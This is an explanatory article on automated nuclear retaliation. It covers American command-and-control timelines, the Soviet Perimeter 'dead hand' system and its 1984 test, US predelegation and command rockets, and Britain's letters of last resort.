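# Automated nuclear retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system, American proposals for an AI dead hand, and autonomous nuclear weapons

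## How nuclear retaliation is ordered and which steps can be automated

Automated nuclear retaliation means having machines carry out some or all of the steps between a nuclear attack on a country and that country's nuclear response. The most extreme form is a dead hand, a system that leaders switch on, typically in a crisis, and that can then bring about a retaliatory launch without further orders from them, even if they are all dead. A fully automatic dead hand needs no further human action, while a semi-automatic one still needs someone, such as a duty officer in a bunker, to act. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for automated retaliation late in the Cold War, and some American analysts have urged the United States to build an equivalent that relies on artificial intelligence (AI). Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that steers itself to its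 target.

Ordering a nuclear strike ordinarily depends on people at almost every step. Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the sensors, people, procedures and links involved. The American version is the easiest to describe because the US government and former officials have made a good deal of it public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

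### From detection to launch

American infrared satellites detect a ballistic missile launch almost at once from the large, hot plume its engines produce. Ground stations process the signal and send it to NORAD, the US-Canadian organisation for aerospace warning; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the process from there, using official documents and interviews with former officials.

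Next, warning teams assess whether an attack is under way and tell their commanders how confident they are. About 10 minutes after launch, land-based missiles come within the roughly 3,000-mile range of large ground radars, which can estimate where the missiles will land. Meanwhile, officers hold an emergency conference and bring in steadily more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately.

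Only the US president can decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the generals can overrule him. A military aide stays close to him with a briefcase, called the "football", that holds prepared strike plans. He can choose one, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) to draw up another if time allows, or wait. If he orders a strike, he proves his identity with a code from a card, and the command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message specifies the plan and the launch time and includes the codes that unlock the weapons.

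Sending the launch order can take as little as one minute. Launch crews compare its codes with sealed ones from their safes and then turn their keys. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about 15 minutes to launch their missiles. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

All these steps have to be completed before the attacking missiles land if the president wants to retaliate by then. The Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for long-range missiles launched from Russian territory, and perhaps half that for missiles launched from the sea closer to the American coast. It also reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide.

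In a rough timeline of 30 minutes, radar data arrive at about minute 10, and sending the order and firing the silo missiles take about 3 minutes at the end. Officers need some of the remaining 17 minutes to interpret the data, reach the president and brief him, and the missiles must be clear of their silos before the first warheads arrive. If a submarine attacks from close to shore, the total is about 15 minutes, which leaves very little time for a decision even if radar picks up the missiles sooner. Knight-Boyle quotes Ronald Reagan's complaint in his memoirs that he had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

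Newer weapons may cut the time further. In *On the Precipice*, a paper on modernising American NC3, Hays (2026) estimates that regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles may give only minutes of warning. Some strategists call this loss of time "attack-time compression", and it is a central premise of the American proposals for a dead hand.

The figure of under 10 minutes applies only to a leader who faces a large attack and wants to fire before it lands. The president might have much longer if a nuclear conflict grew out of a conventional one or began with a small strike. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios.

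### Always and never

The whole chain must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off without his order. Hays calls this the "always/never rule". Specialists also call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control.

The United States duplicates nearly everything in its launch system so that a valid order will always be carried out. The launch message travels by satellite, by several kinds of radio, and from aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 ICBMs, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch them, so a launch could still go ahead if the six officers in the other three crews refused. STRATCOM also tests crews and quantifies how reliably they carry out command procedures, according to Hayes's (2026) *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*,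 a study of one of the command's released instructions.

Several obstacles are meant to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. Two people must confirm and act together at critical points. Certain arming steps require more knowledge than any single person has. Electronic locks called permissive action links keep most American warheads from arming without the right codes. Hays notes that the designers of these locks slowed the process to leave time for a last human check.

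The two demands conflict. An extra lock or signature makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it can also fail when a real order comes through a damaged network. A dead hand heavily favors the "always" demand. To secure retaliation after the leaders have died, it removes the requirement that a living leader approve it.

But not everyone in the chain can judge whether an order is justified. Knight-Boyle points out that launch officers underground have effectively no idea why an order has come or whether an attack is really under way. They can confirm that the codes are genuine. Only the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of STRATCOM know enough to question the order. A semi-automatic dead hand has the same problem, because a duty officer who must approve the launch may know little beyond what the machine displays.

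### Second strike, decapitation and the timing of a reply

A second strike is nuclear retaliation with forces that have survived an attack. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers are the most likely to survive, as Shanahan notes, because an attacker must first find them. An enemy can target every silo because silos don't move.

Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their launch. A decapitation attack aims to kill the leadership, or cut it off, before it can give that order. American planners feared such an attack from the Soviet Union, so they built command posts inside mountains and, from the 1960s, kept aircraft with a command staff in the air at all times. Today the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying headquarters for the president, and the E-6B, a converted 707, can pass orders to submarines or launch ICBMs if the crews on the ground cannot. These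 measures are meant to keep alive someone who can act, and a dead hand is another way to address the same problem.

A country must also choose when to retaliate. Under launch on warning, it fires after its sensors report incoming missiles but before any has exploded. It can instead wait for nuclear detonations on its soil and reply with whatever weapons survive. Sources define "launch under attack" differently. The Congressional Research Service uses it for a reply that leaves before most of the attacking warheads have exploded, while Hays uses it for a reply after the first detonations. Hays calls waiting for the whole attack to finish "ride out". The United States keeps elements of all these options in its plans and does not reveal which it prefers.

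William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, criticize the option of launching on warning because the threat of losing the silo missiles on the ground pushes the president toward firing them. Supporters of the present posture reply, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, that the president does not have to launch on warning and that American forces can withstand an initial attack. Both points seem right but incomplete. The president can wait, and if he does, he would probably lose the silo missiles but not the submarines. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, adds that he could also lose the command system, which is the danger that a dead hand is supposed to cover. China faces this dilemma too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*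 describes its development of a similar ability to fire before an incoming strike detonates.

### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

Launch on warning depends on accurate warning. To guard against false alarms, the United States uses "dual phenomenology", which means drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and ground radar. The satellites detect heat from a missile's engines early in the flight, and the radars later detect radio waves reflected off the missile or warhead. Solar glare might resemble a rocket plume in infrared data, but it would not also produce a radar track heading for North America.

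*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail, using a 2011 STRATCOM instruction. Operators first detect an event against background noise, which includes the aurora and known satellites, then assess whether it threatens the United States or its interests, and finally notify the command centres. At each stage they can adjust how readily the system reports. A more sensitive setting catches more real launches but also produces more false reports, and STRATCOM concedes that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders knowingly accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, but STRATCOM requires warning of an attack on the United States itself to be both quick and unambiguous.

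This safeguard has limits. Radar confirmation takes about a third of a missile's 30-minute flight, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president might decide before the confirmation arrives. The Jamestown Foundation presents confirmation by both sources as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. The Congressional Research Service describes it only as part of how the warning system prepares its assessment for the president, which fits better with his freedom to decide as he likes. Two sensors also cannot detect errors made by the computers or people that combine their reports, and neither sensor can show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

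### What "automation" can mean

Computers have been part of this chain from the start. In the 1950s the American air-defence network SAGE used computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically detecting missile plumes. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that human operators still interpret the results.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* states that NC3 has long used AI for tasks such as identifying and tracking threats. Shanahan, however, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Much of the apparent conflict may come from different definitions of "AI" and "NC3". People also use "automation" loosely, for three different things further down the chain.

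A machine can be built to start a launch without human approval, as in a fully automatic dead hand. It checks reports of an attack against conditions that people set beforehand and starts the launch if those conditions are met, without anyone judging the particular case.

Using a machine to relay a launch order is much less radical than letting it decide whether to launch. The radio equipment on an E-6B relays the president's message to submarines. A command rocket, a missile with a radio transmitter in place of its warhead, broadcasts launch orders as it flies. A machine can also pass on launch authority, as in a semi-automatic dead hand. If it loses contact with the leadership and detects signs of an attack, it might release that authority to a duty officer, who then decides whether to launch. The machine determines whether those conditions are met, so a false reading could leave the officer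 deciding whether to retaliate for an attack that never happened.

Automation can also guide a weapon after a human has launched it. An autonomous delivery vehicle such as Poseidon has to navigate a long journey by itself, but a person can still make the decision to attack in the ordinary way before launch. The risks arise afterwards, for instance if the vehicle goes astray or the country that launched it changes its mind. Older weapons share some of this risk, since an ICBM cannot be recalled either.

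Confusing automated launch decisions with automated relays or steering leads to bad arguments. A false alarm can directly trigger a machine that makes the launch decision, but it can trigger a relay only if a person or machine first issues an order, and it does not affect how a weapon already in flight steers. A rule requiring a human to make the launch decision would ban a fully automatic dead hand but still allow command rockets and self-steering weapons.

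### Two dead hands, two triggers

Two fully automatic dead hands can behave differently depending on what triggers them. Suppose a country has switched one on during a crisis, and at noon a fault in its warning network produces a convincing report of 200 missiles due to land at 12:30. If the trigger is a report of incoming missiles, the system launches well before 12:30, because that trigger is meant to get the silo missiles away before they are hit, and the country starts a nuclear war because of a fault. If the trigger is nuclear explosions, the sensors detect none at 12:30 and the system does not launch.

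If the 200 missiles are real, the dead hand that acts on warning fires the silo missiles before the warheads reach them. The one that waits for explosions may lose the silos, and can retaliate only if enough of its sensors, communication links and weapons survive the attack. In practice it depends on second-strike forces such as submarines and mobile missiles.

A nuclear explosion is much better evidence of a nuclear attack than a radar track. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, notes that missile warning is different from detecting a nuclear detonation, and that a strike becomes unambiguously nuclear only at the end of the missile's flight. A barrage of conventional missiles could set off a dead hand that acts on warning, but not one that requires a nuclear blast. The United States has separate sensors for such blasts, mostly aboard its GPS satellites, although Hays finds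 that modernisation of these sensors has lagged.

But a detonation alone does not show who caused it, or whether it was an accident, a single limited strike or the start of an all-out attack. The designer of a dead hand that waits for explosions must still decide how many must occur, where, and what else must be true before the system treats the country's leaders as dead.

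## What insiders and a 1984 test reveal about the Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter, its system for automated retaliation, secret throughout the Cold War. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces and later agreed to talk about it.

Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former launch officer for American ICBMs, brought Perimeter to public attention in a New York Times article. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Around the same time, a Pentagon contractor was questioning retired Soviet generals and weapons engineers, and *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compiled their testimony. In 2009 Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build Perimeter, described the system to Wired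 magazine, and the journalist David Hoffman published *The Dead Hand*.

The insiders all describe command rockets as the last link to the missiles, but they disagree about whether a machine could fire those rockets without a human decision.

### Why Soviet planners wanted it

Soviet commanders feared an American first strike. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that he had firmly believed in this danger from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. An attack by submarine-launched missiles would have given barely 13 minutes' warning, according to *The Dead Hand*, a blog post by a historian of doomsday weapons (Smith, 2009).

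In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which made the Soviet political leadership a target. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that American officials leaked this part of the directive so that Moscow would know about it. The United States was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry, joined Korobushin's interview with Hines and colleagues. He argued that the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

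Hoffman found signs of this fear in the agendas of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission. In the third quarter of 1983, the commission held about 20 meetings on the Pershings and none on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which had received far more publicity.

But the Pershings cannot explain why the project began. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, dates the start of development to 1974, six years before Carter's directive and nine years before the Pershings arrived. The missiles may have made Soviet leaders more anxious to finish the system.

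Another worry was that Soviet leaders might be too shaken or ill to make a sound decision within minutes, or any decision at all. In a 1972 exercise, the General Staff told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a general's recollection that Brezhnev trembled when it was time to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in late 1984, spent much of his time in office in hospital.

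The existing command network also had weaknesses. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer from 1964 to 1990, told Hines et al. that his colleagues first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, then on guaranteeing that authorized ones would happen. They automated the transmission of orders and duplicated it across telephone and radio channels. But according to Beudot, many officers who received a launch order during exercises tried to call headquarters to check it. A rocket that sends its orders directly to the missiles bypasses damaged lines and hesitant officers.

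### From activation to launch

In Blair's account, the General Staff had to switch Perimeter on by sending a "fail deadly" message from its underground war room to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally withheld so that lower ranks could not launch missiles by themselves. Once the station had that part, it could act without hearing from the General Staff again.

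Korobushin also said that the system was normally off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. This fits the general Russian practice described in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in which going to high alert can include activating reserve command centres and reserve communication channels.

It is less clear how early in a crisis the Soviets would have activated Perimeter. Korobushin's words allow for activation days before an attack, while Hoffman describes a leader who turns the system on after receiving warning of an imminent strike. The timing matters because Perimeter could not retaliate if the first American warheads killed the leadership before anyone sent the activating message.

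Once active, the system looked for physical signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast). Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that it used seismic, light and radiation sensors. As with the American warning system, using more than one kind of sensor helps to rule out natural events, in this case earthquakes.

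Perimeter is therefore the kind of dead hand that acts only after explosions. Danilevich said the command rockets would launch only after a strike had landed and seismic activity showed it was massive. None of the witnesses said how many explosions were required or how close to Moscow they had to be.

The system also checked whether the leaders could still communicate. Blair describes electronic devices that registered a break in contact with the General Staff. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarizes Yarynich's version, in which the system tried to reach political and military leaders after detecting an explosion and treated their silence as a sign that retaliation was due. This adds less protection than an independent check would, because one large explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the cables, even if the leaders were alive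 in a shelter.

If both conditions were met, the next step fell to the duty officers in the bunker. Hoffman describes three or four of them inside a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They had a checklist: whether the switch was on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they had authority to launch. Beudot places the bunker in the Ural Mountains, but may be confusing it with other sites. Blair mentions deep command posts under construction in the Urals, but they were meant to send orders to submerged submarines.

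The launch order then travelled from a buried low-frequency antenna to the command rockets, which stood as far as 600 miles away. Korobushin said their silos could withstand pressures of 240 kilograms per square centimetre (about 3,400 pounds per square inch), more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet silos. The rockets recorded the instructions, launched automatically, and flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting launch signals.

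The surviving ICBMs would respond directly to those signals. Blair writes that they would not need local crews to launch them, and that even missiles on trucks would fire automatically. By Beudot's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers with at least 6,420 warheads in 1985, though an American attack would have destroyed many of them before they could fire. Once a command rocket was in the air, nobody further down the chain of command could refuse to launch, whereas American launch crews can.

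It is doubtful that the signals also reached submarines. The Independent reported in 1993 that the rockets would broadcast to them, but the Blair article it was reporting on describes signals only to land-based missiles.

### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, a missile took off from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. About 40 minutes later an R-36M, a heavy ICBM that NATO called the SS-18, left its silo in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked both missiles and saw nothing remarkable. Western analysts learned only years later that the first launch had caused the second.

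Blair reconstructed the exercise from his interviews. The General Staff first sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket at Kapustin Yar. The rocket flew within radio range of the SS-18s in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them. That missile launched and headed for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, on Russia's Pacific coast.

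American tracking is evidence for the two launches and the interval between them, but it could not show by itself that one missile had sent the launch order to the other. For that claim, Blair relied on unnamed Russian informants and on American officials who, he wrote, confirmed key details, though he did not say which.

If his reconstruction is right, the test showed that a rocket could relay a launch order to an ICBM hundreds of miles away without help from a local crew. It could not fully test the trigger, because no nuclear weapon exploded near Moscow that day and the General Staff was alive and running the exercise. Neither Blair nor Smith explains whether the organizers fed false signals to the sensors or skipped that step. The test also cannot establish whether a person in the bunker had to approve the launch.

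The timing is also odd. Blair says the command rockets fly for 30 minutes. If this one did, it came down about 10 minutes before the SS-18 took off, although Korobushin said that Soviet missiles could be ready to fire in 60 seconds. The order may have specified a later launch time, or the organizers may have held the second missile back for some other reason.

There is also some doubt about which missile served as the command rocket. Blair says the test used an SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, but that the rockets on duty were kept in SS-17 silos or on mobile SS-25 launchers. Korobushin's description of special hardened silos fits the SS-17 best. The SS-20 may have been a stand-in for the test, or Blair's informants may have misremembered. Accounts of the flight vary even more. Korobushin describes the rockets going "into orbit", while Beudot puts them only 30 miles up. Neither fits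 a half-hour flight, in which a missile would climb hundreds of miles and then fall back to Earth.

The accounts also give different dates. Korobushin said that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed a system for ordering missile launches. Smith says Perimeter became operational 20 years after the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which imagined such a machine, and Beudot says it entered service in 1985. The dates could all be right if Korobushin meant an early version and the others meant the complete system. Yarynich worked on Perimeter's final phase in 1984, which supports the later dates.

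### Did a person still have to decide?

According to Blair's 1993 article, once the system was activated, everything was automated except "certain mechanical procedures", which a small team had to be present to carry out. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

Yarynich and Hoffman give the people in the bunker a much larger role. In their accounts, the machinery determined that the launch conditions had been met, and authority then passed to the duty officers. Hoffman called these officers a "human firewall". He said that the real Dead Hand was a version without them, which the Soviets planned but abandoned because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers.

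Blair and Hoffman may well have been describing the same few people. Both describe a small crew underground that must act before the rockets launch, which makes the system semi-automatic. It is unclear whether the crew would really have made a decision. Hoffman told ABC News that some people thought well-drilled officers would release the rockets without hesitation, while others thought they would stop to think. Yarynich believed the crew might refuse, since there would be little point in retaliating if half the world was already gone.

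Like American launch crews, even officers willing to refuse would have struggled to find out whether the attack was real, and they were by definition cut off from anyone who could tell them more. They could have prevented a launch if something seemed badly wrong, but they had little means of catching a convincing error.

The testimony that Hines and colleagues collected raises the more serious possibility that the Soviet Union did deploy the fully automatic version. Korobushin told them that a system was in place that would launch all remaining missiles, without anyone pushing a button, even if every command centre and leader were gone. Few people were in a better position to know, because he had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

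Nine months later, in September 1993, Surikov contradicted him. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, and that he had presented it to his institute's director and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry. Surikov said both men approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized".

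Danilevich agreed that the automatic system had never gone beyond an idea. He told Hines and colleagues that the Soviets had rejected it because it could start an accidental nuclear war. He confirmed that they had built command rockets, which he compared to a similar American system. When his interviewer remarked that someone had to push a button to launch the American rockets, Danilevich agreed, but he did not say plainly whether the same was true of the Soviet ones.

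Burr and Savranskaya, who published the interviews for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, write that "several" of the witnesses said the automatic trigger was deployed for use in crises. They cite four interviews on the subject, with Danilevich, Kataev, Korobushin and Surikov. Danilevich and Surikov denied that the trigger was deployed, so "several" seems to mean Korobushin and Kataev.

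Korobushin and Kataev were not fully independent sources, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part. The interviewers generally tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing one another, but did not manage it this time. Danilevich came from the General Staff and Surikov from a missile research institute. Danilevich was also an assistant to Akhromeev from 1984, which would have given him a good view of the decision that Surikov describes.

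All these witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. A retired general might want to impress a former enemy with the certainty of Soviet retaliation, or to reassure him that his country had never done anything so reckless. Surikov's account is somewhat more credible because it includes an unflattering admission that the General Staff had rejected his design. But both his interview and Korobushin's survive only as summaries based on notes. Korobushin might have been describing the deployed rockets and the rejected trigger together, and the note-taker might have missed the distinction. Akhromeev died in 1991, before either man gave his account.

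Smith took the interviews to mean that the system may have been fully automatic. This is possible, but it requires believing Korobushin over Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich. Hoffman's conclusion is not fully independent evidence, because Yarynich was one of his sources. Even so, the evidence favours the view that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system, rejected it, and built one with people in the bunker. It is much more certain that the command rockets existed, since witnesses on both sides of this dispute confirm it.

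### Giving leaders a reason to wait

Some of those who studied Perimeter say it was meant to prevent a mistaken launch, although it sounds like a device for making war more likely. According to Smith, Nicholas Thompson spoke at length with Yarynich for an article in Wired, and argued there that the system's purpose was to stop an overeager leader from launching too soon in a crisis.

Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received a report of incoming missiles could launch at once and risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, or wait and risk dying before he gave any order. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the report was false, there would be no explosions and no launch. Hoffman put the leader's reasoning this way to ABC News: "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." If the report was true, retaliation would follow even if the leader died.

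Danilevich said that Soviet officers had seen launching on warning as problematic because things like flocks of geese could cause false alarms.

Blair came to accept this reasoning. In 1993 he had written that the risk of an accidental launch clearly grew in a crisis, which is when the system would be on. In 2009 he told ABC News that Perimeter relieved pressure on the leaders and so made them less likely to launch on a false warning, and "that made everyone safer". He still regarded its continued existence as a symptom of grave danger. His 1993 and 2009 claims could both be true, because Perimeter could reduce the danger that a leader would launch by mistake while adding a smaller danger that the system itself would malfunction.

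This purpose would also help explain the secrecy. The United States would presumably have to know about a system meant to deter it, but not about one meant to reassure the Kremlin. Yarynich and Hoffman both thought the secrecy was a mistake. Hoffman said he did not know the reason for it, but guessed that Soviet officials feared the Americans would target the system if they learned about it.

The Soviet Union would still have lost many of its silo missiles by waiting. Danilevich thought this loss was tolerable, because planners believed that a tenth of the original arsenal could cause unacceptable damage. He also pointed to mobile missiles and submarines, which he considered practically impossible to destroy. Surikov was much less confident. He told Hines and colleagues that truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond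 effectively, so these leaders preferred to strike first if they expected an attack. Perimeter could have changed their minds only if they trusted it a great deal.

Korobushin said that the main aim of the control systems he oversaw was to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. Satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm their course at about 14 minutes. The launch order took 13 seconds to reach every site. If the leaders spent 10 minutes deciding after the radar confirmation, nearly four minutes would remain, and the missiles needed only one minute to get ready. The Rocket Forces were therefore still planning to launch on warning, whatever alternative Perimeter gave them.

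But this timetable works only for missiles that take half an hour to arrive. The Kremlin estimated that a Pershing could reach Moscow in less time than the leaders needed to decide. Perimeter would have been most useful against such short-range attacks, but only if someone switched it on in the few minutes available.

None of the witnesses describes a Soviet leader switching Perimeter on, or holding back from launching because he knew it was there. The calming effect that people described as the system's purpose is plausible, but they did not observe it.

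### What is known of its present state

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize Perimeter and keep it on combat alert. In 2009 Hoffman told ABC News there were signs the Russians had begun to shut down parts of it, but Blair said that as far as he knew its status was essentially unchanged. Thompson believed the system was still in place but on lower alert.

Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get launch orders to missiles that other channels could not reach. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same forces, told the military weekly Zvezda that the system was working and had been improved. But he warned that Russia would have little left by the time the system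 acted, because it could launch only the missiles that had survived the enemy's first strike.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. His remark was a threat and contained no technical information.

Karakaev's description fits a relay for launch orders, while Yesin's fits a system that waits for explosions. Neither man's remarks establish whether officers in the bunker still have to approve a launch, which sensors the system uses, or what Russia has improved. Both men had an interest in making Russian retaliation seem certain. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that relatively few details of Perimeter are public even now. In 1984 American intelligence tracked both launches but did not recognize what the Soviet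 Union was testing, so watching missile tests from outside may not help much.

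## Delegated authority, sealed orders and declared automatic strikes

Perimeter's machinery determined when Soviet duty officers received authority to launch. Other countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders by giving people instructions in advance. American presidents authorized senior commanders to act under stated conditions, and British prime ministers write letters for submarine captains to open after a catastrophe. North Korea has threatened in law to launch an "automatic" nuclear strike.

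### Advance authority for American commanders

Predelegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. In 1956 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* left it to the president to decide what authority "may be given in advance". According to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, President Dwight Eisenhower had already begun using this power in the mid-1950s, first approving instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. A 1957 draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and necessary military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

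Eisenhower then extended the policy to other kinds of attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed that he discussed it at a White House conference in December 1958 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the instructions were most likely to be used after a nuclear attack on the United States, if "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Defense Department.

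The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wrote versions for individual commanders. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* went to the head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the long-range bombers. One paragraph covers a case where a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred, as authenticated through prescribed procedures", and he cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed the passage on what he could do next. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required that commander to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

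The head of Strategic Air Command could use his delegated authority under conditions similar to Perimeter's: a nuclear attack and a loss of contact. But in the American case, people had to judge whether both conditions were met.

The loss of contact was a weak safeguard in the Pacific, where radio links between Washington and the headquarters of Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces there, failed for part of nearly every day. Felt also passed his authority down to the next level of command, which included ships and bases that regularly lost touch with him in Hawaii. A local commander who wrongly believed that war had begun might therefore have already been out of contact, which would have met the other condition. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear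 war on his own initiative.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, appear to have kept Eisenhower's instructions. By 1968 the government also had a plan, code-named Furtherance, for a full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2012 show that Johnson changed the plan in October 1968 to allow a more limited response and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The earlier version was closer to a dead hand than Eisenhower's instructions were, because it prescribed a response instead of only permitting commanders to act.

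It is unclear whether or when predelegation ended. In 1998 a senior Clinton administration official declined to discuss it with the Los Angeles Times, but other sources told the newspaper that some elements still existed. Even if it has ended, a president could bring it back. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a study of command arrangements in several countries, concludes that American law allows the president to delegate the power to order nuclear strikes to subordinate officers.

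A commander with advance authority could choose not to use it, but the officers below him would have received an order, which is harder to refuse. As The Cipher Brief explains, American officers must refuse an order they know to be unlawful, but they risk a court-martial if they are wrong about the law. After a nuclear attack, they would have had little chance to seek legal advice.

### Command posts in the air and rockets that carry orders

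Commanders with authority to retaliate also need a way to reach the weapons. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command always kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air, with a general on board. If an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground, he could take command of the surviving bombers and missiles.

The E-6B has since taken over this role. Arms Control Today (2018) reports that in April 2017 a control system aboard an E-6 launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The test does not show whether anyone aboard may decide to launch. A general on Looking Glass who held advance authority could have carried out the whole process without hearing from the president. The Los Angeles Times found it unclear how many commanders had received such authority.

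The United States also had command rockets, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System. From 1967 the system used a small number of Minuteman II missiles at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. A crew would record a short message, then fire a rocket high enough for its signal to reach forces across a large part of the world. The rocket could repeat the message for up to half an hour. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

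The American message went to bomber and missile crews, who still had to check the codes and carry out the order, whereas Perimeter's signals were meant to launch the ICBMs directly. The American system also had no sensors that could start the process, so someone had to decide to send the message.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on four submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter stays in a safe on board. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

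The prime minister also names a deputy who can take the nuclear decision in his or her place, so the letters matter only if the deputy is also dead or out of reach. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed many of the officials involved, the prime minister's likely choices are to tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

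Before opening the safe, the commander must establish that the British state has ceased to function. According to Hennessy, one of several checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Silence alone is poor evidence, since a broken transmitter or a faulty receiver could cause it. But the commander has far more time than a president facing incoming missiles. If the enemy cannot find his submarine, he can listen for days and compare many sources.

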